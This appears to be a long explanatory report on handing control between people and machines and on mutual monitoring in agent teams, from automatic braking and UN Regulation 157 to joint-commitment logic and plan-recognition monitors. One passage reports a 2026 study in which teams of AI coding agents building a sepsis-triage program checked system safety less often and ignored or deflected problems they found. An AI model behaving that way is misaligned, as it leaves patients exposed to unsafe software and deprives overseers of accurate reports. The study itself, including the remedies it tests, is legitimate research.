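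They compare a car that warns the driver with one that brakes automatically. Both intervene only if the computer judges that the situation is dangerous and that the driver isn't braking. In the formulas below, d is the probability that the computer recognises a real danger, n is the probability that it correctly sees that the driver isn't braking, and h is the probability that the driver acts on a warning. If the computer's two judgements fail independently, the probability of preventing an accident is

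with a warning: d × n × h

with automatic braking: d × n

Automatic braking can't do worse, because h is at most 1. But the computer may also mistake a safe situation for a dangerous one. If it does so with probability f, both systems intervene needlessly with probability f × n. A needless warning annoys drivers and makes them distrust the system, while needless braking may cause the car behind to hit them.

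The choice therefore depends on how rare real danger is. In an invented example, 100 of a million moments in which the driver isn't braking are dangerous, d and n are both 0.99, h is 0.7 and f is 0.001. Automatic braking would prevent 98 accidents and warnings would prevent 69, while each system would intervene needlessly about 990 times. Braking is better if preventing one more accident is worth replacing about 34 needless warnings with needless brakings.

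The computer can make fewer false judgements by collecting data for longer. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that the delay is a bigger problem for warnings than for automatic braking, because a late warning leaves the driver less time to react. However, their formula counts every correct use of the brakes as a prevented accident, even though immediate braking won't stop the car in time if the computer waits too long.

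Another example is a driver who is about to move into the path of a faster car. Under "hard protection", the driver's car temporarily ignores the driver's steering. Under "soft protection", the steering wheel becomes stiffer, but the driver can still turn it with more force. Soft protection lets a driver avoid debris that the sensors have missed, but it also lets a mistaken driver cause the accident.

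Machines misjudge situations, which is one reason to leave the final decision with a person. Another is that some decisions belong to a person even if the machine would judge them better. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (Gillespie, 2022) gives the example of a care robot that brings medicine to an elderly person at home. If the person refuses the medicine, forcing them to take it would legally be assault. The robot can offer it again five minutes later, and after several refusals it can alert someone with medical training.

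Machine takeover is easiest to defend when there is no time to ask and the person would almost certainly agree, as when a driver is about to hit the car in front. The two robot operators who wanted to stay near their targets had time to decide and knew about the battery, so the argument for overruling them is much weaker. It would be stronger if the robot were about to run out of power where nobody could recover it.

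### Ten seconds to take the wheel

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers the opposite kind of handover, in which a machine has to return control to a person who may not be paying attention. It applies to cars that stay in their lane and keep their distance without the driver's help. When such a car reaches its limits, it issues a "transition demand", which tells the driver to take over. The car keeps driving in the meantime and must intensify the warning within 4 seconds.

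If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a "minimum-risk manoeuvre", normally no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand started. It switches on its hazard lights and slows in its lane until it stops or the driver takes over. It is designed to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, it may start this manoeuvre immediately.

The regulation originally applied to speeds of up to 60 km/h, and an amendment in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h. At 60 km/h a car covers 167 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 35 metres to stop at the maximum intended braking. At 130 km/h it covers 361 metres and needs another 163 to stop, more than half a kilometre in total. When the problem is predictable, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop in time even if the driver never reacts.

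The regulation also requires some evidence that the driver is ready. If the driver responds only by taking hold of the wheel, the system must confirm that they are attentive before it switches off, for instance by checking that they are looking at the road. The robot experiments suggest that this check is sensible but limited, since several people looked at an alarm without understanding the situation.

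Clause 5 of the search contract has none of these provisions. A revised clause could require drone B to keep flying itself until the operator has opened its video feed and moved the control stick, and to hover if this hasn't happened within 10 seconds. The designer would also have to decide how long it should hover, because stopping doesn't remove every risk. A car stopped in a motorway lane is still in danger from the traffic behind it, and a hovering drone uses up its battery.

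### A program that learns who should drive

In *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024) trained a "manager" program to choose whether a human or an AI controls a car, rather than writing a rule for each situation. The chosen driver stays in control until the car breaks a constraint, such as a speed limit or a minimum distance from other cars. The manager then chooses again, and may keep the same driver. In the researchers' earlier designs, the manager chose at every step.

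The manager knows nothing about how either driver makes decisions. It learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program receives a score for its results. At the end of each trip the score is

R = 1[goal reached] − tanh(δ × Σ ρₓcₓ)

Here ρₓ is the frequency of violations of type x and cₓ is their cost, which is 5 for speeding, 20 for driving too close and 75 for a collision. The function tanh keeps the penalty below 1, and the scaling factor δ is 300. Taken literally, these values almost erase the difference between the costs. Speeding with a frequency of only 0.01 already gives tanh(15), which is practically 1, so the penalty for a collision can't be noticeably higher. The manager would still learn to avoid collisions, because they prevent the car from reaching its goal, but a smaller δ would better preserve the differences between the costs.

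Fuchs and colleagues tested the manager in a simulated junction without traffic lights, where two other cars mostly did not try to avoid the team's car. Both drivers were programs, and the experimenters impaired their vision in different ways. One might see poorly in the dark or in fog, while another failed to notice cars of a certain colour. When one driver had perfect vision, the manager learned to prefer that driver and did about as well as it did alone. When both had flaws, the team in some cases reached about 187% of the better driver's performance.

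This shows that a program can learn which driver to trust from results alone, but it leaves out much of the handover problem. The simulated human takes over instantly and is no less aware of the traffic after not driving for a while. With real people, a manager would also have to learn how long each person needs before they can drive safely.

A manager that waits for a violation may also act too late. The simulated drivers try to keep at least 10 metres from other cars, and the manager uses similar limits. At the top speed of 9.5 metres per second, a car braking at the simulation's rate of 1.8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If a stationary car is 10 metres ahead, switching to a better driver won't prevent the collision. Fuchs and colleagues acknowledge that the decisive mistake may happen well before the collision. A constraint based on stopping distance would give the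 new driver a better chance of braking in time.

Two years later, Mirsky and colleagues still list the decision to act, ask or transfer control among the open problems for AI agents.

### Deciding the degree of autonomy in advance

A team can also agree beforehand how much freedom each member has in each situation. In *Flexible Autonomy and Context in Human-Agent Collectives*, Dybalova (2017) does this with norms, defining autonomy as the freedom to select a course of action. A norm can set only a goal, or it can also restrict the method. Each norm specifies when it applies, so an agent's freedom can change without a new order. For example, drone A might be free to choose its own route through sector 3 but have to stay below 50 metres whenever a helicopter is nearby.

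Norms can also apply to a whole team. A group obligation to search a building can be divided into an obligation for the ground robot to search the cellar and one for drone B to search the roof. The group meets its obligation if both do their part. Each norm has a sanction and a numerical priority, so a software agent can work out which norm to follow when it can't follow them all.

Mercier and colleagues had criticised an earlier system of operator-set rules because the rules could conflict and the robot couldn't adapt its own autonomy. Numerical priorities help with conflicts, but they are fixed, so a designer still has to foresee which norm will matter more. Dybalova tested the framework with mixed teams of people and software agents in Colored Trails, a computer game used to study how people and agents interact. The experiments confirmed that norms can coordinate such teams and vary their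 members' autonomy with the context. The framework was intended for disaster response, where mistakes do much more harm than in a game.

The degree of autonomy matters especially when contact is lost. Under the lease described for drone A, the drone loses its authority if the operator can't renew it. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that for some missions a commander instead grant authority in advance, for a period when nobody will be able to intervene. The commander would do this in an "advance control directive", named after the advance care directives in which patients state what treatment they want if they later can't decide for themselves.

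Devitt's main concern is autonomous weapons, but the examples also include robots searching a collapsed mine. The directive would describe the machine, the conditions it is meant for, the missions it may carry out and the commander's attitude to risk. It would also state which behaviour the manufacturer is responsible for and which the commander is, and require the machine to keep records for later review. For drone A, a directive might cover ten minutes out of contact behind a hill. The drone could finish its current strip, but if it found an injured person, it would have to record the position and climb until it regained contact.

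Commanders would prepare a directive by working through simulations with legal and technical experts. The simulations would slow down machines that act too fast for people to follow and speed up machines that do almost nothing for weeks. Devitt expects directives prepared this way to carry more legal weight, as medical directives do when the patient was well informed and had long discussions with experts. The directive must also cover what the machine should leave undone. For example, a surveillance vessel might come across a stranded boat, and helping it could reveal the vessel's position.

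Devitt reports that medical directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but that much of the evidence shows no link between directives and the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and discussing every possible situation beforehand is very hard. Devitt replies that machines, unlike people, can be limited to a set of authorised actions and won't change their minds. This is only a partial answer, because a machine that follows its instructions can still meet a situation they don't fit, and nobody will be there to notice. The method is therefore most convincing for narrow tasks in places that change little, where the machine also has a safe action to take in any situation its instructions don't cover.

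A directive also wouldn't satisfy everyone who wants human control over weapons. Devitt notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross demands effective human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation. No one can supervise a weapon this way when it is out of contact, however carefully the commander prepared.

### Who is responsible after control has passed?

If drone B hits a bystander shortly after the operator has taken control, the victim needs to know whom to hold liable. Gillespie starts from the requirement that an enquiry must be able to trace every decision and action to an identifiable person or role-holder in the organisation that uses the system or the one that supplies it. A machine can therefore take over a task, but a person or an organisation must be liable for what it does.

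Gillespie arranges the team as a hierarchy with one human leader at the top. Every person or machine below the leader has an "authorised power", the range of actions it may take without asking its superior. Before acting, a machine predicts the results of its options, ranks them and checks whether the best one is within its authorised power. If none of the options is allowed, it switches to a fail-safe procedure and refers the problem to its superior. Tasks can pass from one member to another only if the next level up has authorised the transfer.

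The leader is responsible for human decisions, and the organisation that designed or maintains a machine is responsible for the machine's decisions. Gillespie explains that the Law Commissions of England and Scotland take a similar view of automated vehicles. They consider levels of autonomy legally meaningless, because a vehicle either drives itself or doesn't. If it does, the organisations that supply and maintain the driving system are responsible; otherwise, the driver is. The Commissions also want vehicles to record data for accident enquiries.

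Gros, Tessier and Pichevin discuss a different rule for armed robots in the *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Rights and Duties of Autonomous Agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and Tessier, 2012). It assigns responsibility to the closest person in the chain of command who decided on and authorised the robot's deployment. Investigators then don't have to work out which of the robot's many actions caused the harm, or who had control at that moment. But the rule could also make an officer responsible for a faulty handover between a robot and an operator whom the officer could not supervise.

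Assigning responsibility to whoever has control is harder to justify when that person doesn't know they have it or can't use it. Devitt argues that a person is morally responsible only if they can make their own decision, know the circumstances and are able to act. Someone in a complex system can lose all three conditions and still be blamed. Gillespie tries to prevent this by requiring an interface that gives leaders the information they need to accept responsibility and monitors their workload so that they have time to think. The proposal has been worked out only for hypothetical cases such as the care robot and a planetary rover.

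In the first robot experiment, ten of the 14 operators carried on as if they were in control while the screen showed "supervised". An enquiry that relied on the robot's log would have concluded that the robot was driving from the moment the mode changed. If the mode had instead changed from "supervised" to "manual", an enquiry using the same log would have held the operators responsible for a robot they didn't know they were steering. A log of handovers should therefore record both when the old party gave up control and when the new party confirmed taking it.

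## Why must members of a joint mission monitor one another?

Clause 3 of the search contract requires each drone to check the other's position report every 10 seconds. Drones can fail, which is enough to justify the clause, but theories of joint action provide a more general reason. Agents that share a goal depend on each other for information about it, and this dependence creates duties between them. The classic theory implies a duty to tell teammates what one has learned, but deriving a duty to monitor them takes further argument.

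### Two good intentions don't make a convoy

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) starts with two drivers, one following the other until the follower knows the way home. Both intend to do their part, and each knows this about the other. But if the leader realises that they don't know where the follower lives, they have to drop the intention to lead, and nothing in the arrangement stops them from speeding off. If the follower recognises the road, they can stop following and pull over.

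The arrangement can fail even when neither of these things happens, because each driver knows that either one could happen. When the leader takes an odd turn, the follower may conclude that the leader is lost and make other plans. When the follower stops with engine trouble, the leader may conclude that the follower knows the way and drive on. A follower who expects the leader to drive on may be afraid to stop.

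To rule out such failures, Levesque and colleagues define a joint commitment, building on the commitment of a single agent. An agent is committed to a goal p, for a reason q, if it believes p is false and wants p to become true. It must keep wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p can never become true, or that q no longer holds. For the two drones, p might be "sectors 3 and 4 are fully photographed" and q might be "the hiker is still missing".

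The obvious next step is to treat the two drones as one agent and replace belief with mutual belief. Two agents mutually believe something if both believe it, each believes the other believes it, and so on without end. The drones would then have to keep their shared goal until they mutually believed it was achieved, impossible or no longer needed.

This definition fails when drone A alone discovers that p is impossible. A has to drop p, because a rational agent can't pursue what it believes to be impossible. The drones then no longer share the goal, although they don't yet mutually believe that it is impossible. Since the definition requires them to share the goal until they have that mutual belief, it implies that they never had a joint commitment. Ending the commitment as soon as mutual belief breaks down would be no better, because any doubt about a teammate would then dissolve the team.

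Levesque and colleagues solve this with a "weak goal". Drone A has p as a weak goal if one of these is true:

- A wants p to become true and doesn't believe that it already is.
- A believes that p is true and wants both drones to mutually believe this.
- A believes that p can never become true and wants both drones to mutually believe this.

The drones have a joint commitment to p, for the reason q, if:

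1. they mutually believe that p is false,
2. they mutually believe that both of them want p to become true, and
3. they go on mutually believing that both have p as a weak goal, until they mutually believe that p is true, that p can never become true, or that q no longer holds.

The duty to tell follows from condition 3. Suppose drone A runs into fog at 13:30 that won't lift before the mission ends. A now believes that p is impossible, so it drops p, and strictly speaking the joint commitment is over. But drone B doesn't know about the fog, so the drones don't yet mutually believe that p is impossible, and A must still have p as a weak goal. Only one of the three cases of a weak goal fits A's belief, and in that case A wants both drones to know that p is impossible. A must keep wanting this until they do. The same reasoning applies if A discovers that p has been achieved. Both proofs assume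 that A won't change its mind about p.

The rule is slightly different when a goal becomes pointless. If drone A learns that the hiker has walked home, q is false, but p is neither true nor impossible. A must therefore keep the photographs as a goal until both drones know that the hiker is safe. The definition doesn't strictly require A to tell the other drone, although A can drop the goal only by doing so. A designer could make this duty explicit by adding a fourth case to the weak goal, in which A believes that q is false and has the goal that both drones know it.

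The duty to tell explains why contracts normally require evidence of the work. Meeting the goal isn't enough if the other party can't tell that it has been met. The theory also explains why teams communicate when nothing has changed. Members who share a joint intention are committed to performing an action while mutually believing throughout that they are performing it. People maintain that belief by saying "ready" or "uh-huh", and the drones can maintain it by regularly reporting their positions.

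### A duty to tell is not a duty to look

The derivation starts from a belief that drone A has formed. If drone B's camera fails at 13:20 and neither drone notices, neither has anything to tell the other, so both can fly until 14:00 and return with half the photographs black.

The theory also makes each drone rely heavily on the other's messages. A drone has to keep working even if it suspects that its partner has given up. Levesque and colleagues consider this rational because the partner will eventually report it if the work is futile. For simplicity, they assume that the members can always reach the correct mutual belief. That assumption can fail, for example when a drone hits a tree and can't send a message.

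Even two healthy drones can't reach full mutual belief over an unreliable radio. When drone A sends "sector 3 is finished", it has no confirmation that the message arrived. Drone B can acknowledge it, but then B has no confirmation that the acknowledgement arrived, and every further reply has the same problem. Real teams have to accept something short of full mutual belief, such as a single acknowledgement.

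Later work on teams of reconnaissance robots, which sometimes operated in hostile surroundings, dropped the assumption that a commitment holds until someone reports otherwise. The researchers argued that this assumption relied too heavily on the communication channel and on the robot that gives up to report it. They made each robot responsible for gathering evidence on whether the commitment still holds, including messages, its own observations and what it infers from them. Huber (1995) describes how agents can get such evidence by inferring each other's plans from the actions they observe. If drone B leaves its search line and heads for base, drone A can infer that B has given up, even if B's radio is dead. The inference could be wrong, since B may only be flying around a mast.

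A joint commitment implies a duty to monitor if teammates can fail without reporting it. Each teammate is committed to the whole goal and bases its own work on the assumption that the others are doing their parts. When failures can go unreported, that assumption is reasonable only if someone checks it. How often to check depends on the resources the checks use and how accurate they are.

Checks can also protect the commitment itself. Levesque and colleagues hold that two parties have no joint commitment if one is suspicious of the other's goals. They point out that international treaties usually rely on verification, which can settle suspicions as they arise.

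The checks have to cover whatever could defeat the goal. Clause 3 covers only position, so checks under it would not have revealed the broken camera. To detect that, drone A would also have to look at one of drone B's photographs occasionally.

Not every team's members can monitor one another. Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge, in *A Tuning Machine for Cooperative Problem Solving*, contrast a group of researchers with a group of spies. The researchers plan together, check on one another and help where needed. Each spy knows only their own part of a plan made by one mastermind and may not know who else is involved, so the mastermind would have to do the monitoring.

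### Duties about the plan

Jennings argues in *On Being Responsible* that a shared goal isn't enough for joint action, because the members must also agree on how to reach it. The paper's example is two programs that help repair an electricity network. After a fault, one drafts a plan for restoring power, and the other simulates the plan to see whether it would overload parts that still work. Both may have the goal of producing a safe plan, but they won't produce one together unless they agree on these steps.

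Joint responsibility adds a commitment to a common plan and requires each member to be able to contribute something. A member should stop following the plan if the goal has already been met, if a teammate is no longer committed to the plan, or if the plan has failed in one of three ways.

| Failure | Meaning | Example in the search mission |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | Following the plan no longer leads to the goal. | Low cloud forces the drones down, so their photographs leave gaps between strips. |
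| Unattainable | Someone can't carry out a step. | The ground robot can't reach its building because a bridge is out. |
| Violated | Someone could have carried out a step but didn't. | Drone B skipped a strip to save time. |

A member that stops must try to tell the others that it has stopped and why. The reason helps the team decide whether to make a new plan, recruit a new member or give up.

With these duties, the team can learn of a problem earlier than with a duty about the goal alone. If drone B skips a strip at 13:10, the team can still achieve the goal, because either drone could go back for the strip. The theory of Levesque and colleagues therefore doesn't require anyone to report the problem yet, but under Jennings's rules, a drone that learns of the skipped strip must tell the team, which still has 50 minutes to fix the problem.

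Jennings's formula has a member continue only while it believes that all its teammates are committed, whereas the accompanying explanation has it stop once it believes that something is wrong, for example that a teammate is no longer committed. After 20 seconds of radio silence, drone A may not know whether its teammates are still committed. Under the formula it would then stop, which brings back the convoy's problem, so a designer should follow the explanation.

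Jennings's duties also begin with what a member believes, but a shared plan can easily create a duty to look by making each check one of its steps. In one example from Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge, three agents set out to prove a theorem, and one has the task of checking the others' proofs. Clause 3 does much the same for the drones. If the clause is part of the plan, a drone that skips a check violates the plan, and a teammate that notices must tell the others.

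### Who acts and who answers for a group?

Clause 3 gives each drone its own duty. A contract could instead require the team as a whole to check every drone's position every 10 seconds, but it would then have to specify who does the checking and who is to blame if nobody does.

*Group Norms for Multi-Agent Organisations* (Aldewereld, Dignum and Vasconcelos, 2016) distinguishes between the agents a norm addresses, the agents that must act on it and the agents that answer for a breach. A law requiring children under 16 to attend school addresses the children, who must also act on it, but their parents answer for a breach. A removal company's contract to move a piano addresses the company, which also answers for the result, but a specialist subcontractor may do the lifting.

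The duty to act and the blame for failure can each fall on every member individually, on a representative or on the whole group, which gives nine combinations. For example, each child in a class may have to clean their own table, and the whole class misses break if one doesn't. Or a secretary may have to take the minutes of a meeting while the chairman is responsible for them. Collective blame gives members a reason to monitor each other, but it punishes those who did their part and doesn't identify who failed.

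Recent experiments suggest that naming one agent helps. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had an AI manager and eight AI coders build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but it was impossible to do both. When both used Claude Mythos Preview, teams caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. The share was about 35 points lower with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but no more than about 5 points lower with two less capable models.

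Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check the safety of the whole system, and more likely to ignore or deflect problems they found. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system didn't close the gap. Naming one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked better, but how well it worked varied across models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. Since the safety lead had both a duty to look for problems and the authority to fix them, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

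### Dividing the 10-second check

In *Fair decomposition of group obligations*, Alechina, van der Hoek and Logan show how to turn a group's duty into duties for individual agents. The group norm lists the actions that someone must perform at each step, and the list can repeat forever. Each agent states how often it is willing to perform each action. An acceptable assignment covers every action, respects these offers and never gives an agent two actions at once.

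Fairness constraints then rule out certain patterns. One of them forbids any agent i to perform an action a twice in a row:

□(done(a, i) → ○¬done(a, i))

Here □ means "always" and ○ means "at the next step".

Suppose each step lasts 10 seconds and the group norm requires either drone A or drone B to check the other at every step. Having the same drone do every check is unfair, but alternating between them satisfies the constraint.

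A program that searches for a fair pattern needs a limit on its search. Alechina and colleagues prove that if a fair pattern exists, there is one no longer than max(k, k^(d/N + 1)) repetitions of the norm's cycle, where k is the number of assignments for one cycle, N is the number of steps in a cycle and d is the nesting depth of the constraint's time operators. For the drones, k = 2, N = 1 and d = 2, so the program never has to search beyond eight steps, and it finds a solution after two.

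This division is fair but less safe than clause 3, because each drone now goes 20 seconds between checks instead of 10. This happens because the norm specifies how many checks to make but not which drone to check. A better norm would require a check on each drone at every step. Since neither drone should check itself, each would have to check the other every time, as clause 3 already requires, so they could not take turns.

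The ground robot could make turns possible if it can check both drones. One of the fairness constraints in the paper gives every agent a day of rest each week. A similar constraint for the search mission could give every member a rest at least once in any three steps, and this pattern satisfies it:

| Time | Check on drone A | Check on drone B | At rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | drone B | drone A | ground robot |
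| 10 s | ground robot | drone A | drone B |
| 20 s | drone B | ground robot | drone A |

The pattern repeats every 30 seconds. This rotation guards against a broken checker. If drone A's checking software fails silently, the ground robot still checks drone B once per cycle, whereas under clause 3 no member would check it.

Dividing the duty also settles who is responsible for a breach. If the ground robot misses its check at 20 seconds, it alone is responsible. Alechina and colleagues also allow duties that depend on earlier steps, such as a duty to inspect a drone after someone else has reported it. If nobody makes the report, the agent assigned to inspect the drone isn't responsible.

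Finding an assignment is easy for three robots but can be hard for large teams. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

### A failed space suit on Mars

In *Implementing Collective Obligations in Human-Agent Teams using KAoS Policies*, van Diggelen, Bradshaw and colleagues made a simulated Mars crew of five astronauts and two rovers collectively responsible for ensuring everyone's safety. This obligation takes effect when a member observes a dangerous event. In the scenario, Benny's space suit fails while Benny and Brenda are collecting rocks.

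The researchers describe eight kinds of team, based on three choices. The team can appoint a leader in advance or wait for a volunteer. The leader can give tasks to named individuals or to the whole team. And either the leader or the members themselves can make sure that the steps happen in the right order. All eight teams share the same core rules, which run on a policy system called KAoS:

- The leader takes on the team's obligation as its own, and may make plans and ask members to act.
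- A member that observes the dangerous event must notify the leader.
- If there is no leader, a member that can meet the obligation must volunteer to lead, and the system accepts only the first volunteer. A member that can't meet it must notify the whole team.
- A member that finishes a task must notify whoever requested it. If it knows who acts next, it notifies that member instead.

In the most centralised team, Brenda notified the leader, Herman. Herman asked a rover to bring Benny to the habitat, then Albert to operate, and then Anne to nurse, waiting for each task to finish before requesting the next. This took seven messages. In the least centralised team, Brenda notified all six other members, and Anne volunteered to lead. Anne put all three tasks to the team at once, and a rover, Albert and Herman took them on. This took six messages to individuals and five to the whole team, but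 the crew didn't depend on any one leader being available.

These two event logs show that the rules can produce the intended behaviour. Van Diggelen and colleagues didn't measure how fast or reliable the teams were, and they left failures of the plan to future work. If the rover had broken down without reporting it, Herman could have waited indefinitely. The second log ends with Herman nursing Benny and records no message to Anne, so Anne never learns that the plan is complete. No rule obliged Brenda to watch Benny, and the rescue began only because Brenda happened to observe the failure.

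### Mental states or public commitments?

Van Diggelen and colleagues based their rules on obligations instead of beliefs and goals so that even simple agents could take part. Singh goes further and treats the team itself as a party to which each member has commitments, such as to support and coordinate with the others. The members don't need mutual beliefs, or even to know who else is on the team.

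The two views differ most clearly when one drone distrusts another. Levesque and colleagues hold that there is no joint commitment if drone B is suspicious of drone A's goals, even if A thinks there is one. Singh holds that the drones still owe each other whatever they committed to.

The mental-state and public accounts of joint commitment also differ in what an outside observer can check. Suppose drone A flew through fog for ten minutes and never told drone B that the photographs were impossible. If the commitment is a mental state, A neglected its duty only if it believed the photographs were impossible. An investigator might find that belief in a program that stores its beliefs explicitly, but probably not in a neural network. If the commitment is public, the investigator needs to know only whether A owed a report under those conditions and whether it sent one. The investigator can establish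 both from sensor records and message logs, provided they are complete and accurate.

Singh also distinguishes a commitment to bring something about from a commitment to the truth of a claim. Drone B's position report is the second kind. If B reports that it is over sector 4 when it is over sector 5, an observer with radar can establish that the report is false without knowing whether B's sensor failed or someone tampered with it.

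An agent can keep a public commitment and still achieve little. In Singh's example, a nurse who gives a collapsed patient the prescribed dose has done the right thing, even if the patient dies. By the same standard, drone A keeps its commitment if it checks every report on time, even if B's reports are false and A learns nothing from them.

Public commitments are easier to verify than mental states, but the mental theory is a good guide to which commitments a team needs. Under that theory, a member that comes to believe the goal is achieved, impossible or pointless must tell the team. Members must also monitor one another, because a member can fail without reporting it. A designer can make the duty to report checkable by replacing the belief with a measurable condition. For example, drone A could be required to report to the team within 5 seconds whenever its camera has been unable to see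 the ground for two minutes.

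## How much monitoring is enough, and does it happen?

Clause 3 makes each of two drones watch the other, which takes two checks every 10 seconds. If 20 drones all watched each other, they would need 380 checks every 10 seconds, and each drone would have to keep 19 others in view. Kaminka and Tambe (2000), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, call the question of how much watching a team needs the monitoring selectivity problem. They answer it for one kind of failure, in which teammates no longer agree on which plan they are carrying out.

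*I'm OK, You're OK, We're OK*, by Kaminka and Tambe, grew out of failures among simulated helicopter pilots in ModSAF, a battlefield training simulation. In one run, three pilots were to fly to a waypoint, where two attackers would land while a scout flew ahead to find the enemy. One attacker's sensor missed the waypoint, so that attacker flew on with the scout. In another run, the scout found the enemy and called the attackers forward, but one never received the message and stayed on the ground indefinitely. Each pilot treated the others' silence as a sign that all was well. Kaminka and Tambe report collecting dozens of such failures over three years. People watching the display usually saw at once that something was wrong, even when they didn't know what.

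### Inferring a plan from visible behaviour

To give the pilots the same ability, Kaminka and Tambe let each one infer its teammates' plans from how they fly. The monitoring pilot has a copy of the team's plan library. It compares a teammate's speed and altitude with what each plan would produce, and keeps every plan that fits. Several plans can fit, so the pilot may not be able to tell which one its teammate is following.

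| Team plan | Attackers | Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Fly to the waypoint (F) | fly | flies |
| Wait at the waypoint (W) | land | flies ahead |
| Halt on orders from headquarters (H) | land | lands |
| Join the scout (J) | fly | lands or hovers low |

Suppose one attacker has landed under plan W and sees the other attacker on the ground and the scout in the air. An attacker on the ground could be following W or H, and a scout in the air could be following F or W, so there are four possible combinations of their plans. All three pilots follow W in one combination, and the other three each contain a disagreement.

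The monitor needs a rule for choosing among these combinations. An optimistic rule picks the combination with the most agreement, and a pessimistic rule picks the one with the least. Kaminka and Tambe measure agreement as the number of agents divided by the number of different plans, so the three pilots score 3 if they all follow W and 1 if each follows a different plan.

The proofs of what each rule guarantees assume that the whole team is meant to share every team plan, with no subteams doing something else, and that each agent's true plan is always among those the monitor considers possible.

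- With the optimistic rule, every alarm is real. If the team does agree, the true combination is among the candidates and has the highest possible score, so the rule picks it or another with full agreement.
- With the pessimistic rule, the monitor misses no disagreement, for the mirror-image reason.
- No fixed rule that looks only at the level of agreement can guarantee both. If a teammate looks the same under two plans, the monitor has the same candidates whether or not the teammate has switched, so a fixed rule gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one.

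Kaminka and Tambe tested the rules on all eight combinations of pilots seeing or missing the waypoint. The team disagrees in six of these, and in the other two either everyone or no one sees the waypoint.

| Monitor and rule | Disagreements detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker, optimistic | 4 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| Attacker, pessimistic | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 |
| Scout, optimistic | 6 of 6 | 0 of 2 |

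The pessimistic attacker raises an alarm every time, so its perfect detection is worth little by itself. An attacker that uses both rules does better, because when they give the same result about whether there is a disagreement, that result is correct. It has to ask its teammates by radio only when the results differ, which happens in four of the eight cases.

In the second scenario, with the lost message, the optimistic rule detected every disagreement whichever pilot was watching, but it was less good at finding the cause. When neither attacker had received the call, the scout correctly detected a disagreement but wrongly concluded that headquarters had ordered the attackers to halt.

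### Why several simple monitors beat one clever one

The scout did perfectly in the waypoint test because it could tell from the attackers' behaviour whether they were following F or W. It would do badly in other situations, such as when headquarters orders a halt and only the attackers hear it. The scout would see the attackers on the ground, as it expected, and fly on, but the attackers would see the scout flying when it should have landed.

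Kaminka and Tambe turn this into a theorem about distributed monitoring. Suppose that any two team plans have at least one "key agent", a member that visibly behaves differently under the two plans. If every member watches the key agents and uses the optimistic rule, every alarm is real and at least one member notices each disagreement. The two earlier conditions still apply.

The four helicopter plans meet the new condition, since each row of the table above has a different combination of flying and landing. Kaminka and Tambe would count all three pilots as key agents, so each pilot would still have to watch both others. But their proof needs only one key agent for each pair of plans, so the scout and one attacker are enough. This reduces the number of watching relationships from six to four. In a team of one scout and 19 attackers, it would reduce the number from 380 to 38.

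The saving depends on every member being able to see the key agents, which Kaminka and Tambe acknowledge is a strong requirement. In the search mission, a hill between the drones would block that view. The member that notices the disagreement also has to tell the others, possibly over the same radio that caused it.

Some plans look alike. If drone B's search strip points towards base, drone A can't tell by watching whether B is searching or flying home. A designer can look for such pairs of plans beforehand and require a radio message where watching can't distinguish them.

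Checking for agreement also catches only some failures. When all three pilots miss the waypoint and fly on together, they still agree, so this kind of monitor detects nothing wrong. Kaminka and Tambe's preliminary count put disagreements at upwards of 30% of the failures they had collected, which leaves many failures of other kinds, such as Drone B's broken camera.

### How long do teammates disagree?

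The second set of experiments used RoboCup, a simulated football league where games move too fast for players to diagnose every failure. Kaminka and Tambe instead measured afterwards how long a subteam took to agree again once one player had switched plans. They compared two of their own teams, from 1997 and 1998, with and without messages between players. The table gives the average time to agreement in time steps, of which a game has 6,000.

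| Subteam | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 goalies | 32.8 | 5.8 |
| 1997 defenders | 57.5 | 6.8 |
| 1998 goalies | 13.3 | 3.7 |
| 1998 defenders | 13.0 | 4.0 |

The 1998 players had a better view of the field and could more often choose the right plan without being told. Kaminka and Tambe conclude that a designer could fairly safely remove their messages. The scores give weaker support for this. Against the same opponent, the 1997 team lost by an average of 3.4 goals with messages and 4.4 without, and the 1998 team by 1.5 with messages and 2.1 without. The 1998 difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13), but it was more than half the size of the 1997 difference, and 30 games in each condition may have been too few to show whether the messages helped.

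These measurements used the players' own records of their plans. They show how much messages reduce disagreement, but not whether a player could have detected that disagreement by watching.

### Breaches that nobody saw

Plan recognition starts from behaviour that the monitor can see, but sometimes the monitor sees only the states before and after an action. In *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, Criado and Such (2015) work out which unseen actions could have led from one state to the next, then check those actions against the norms.

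In one example, three robots serve six offices, a to f, and no robot may enter an office that another occupies. Cameras cover only some of the corridors.

| Robot | Start | First move | Second move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | to b, seen | to c, seen |
| 2 | d | to a, unseen | to e, unseen |
| 3 | e | to a, unseen | to b, seen |

A monitor that relies on the cameras alone misses a breach that can be inferred from robot 3's movements. The second camera picture of robot 3 shows it leaving office a, so it must have been there after the first move. It started in e and can make only one move at a time, so it went from e to a while robot 1 was still in a, which is a breach.

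Robot 2's case is harder to judge because no camera recorded either of its moves. From d it could go only to a or e, and both were occupied at the start. The monitor can't determine which office Robot 2 entered, but entering either one broke the rule.

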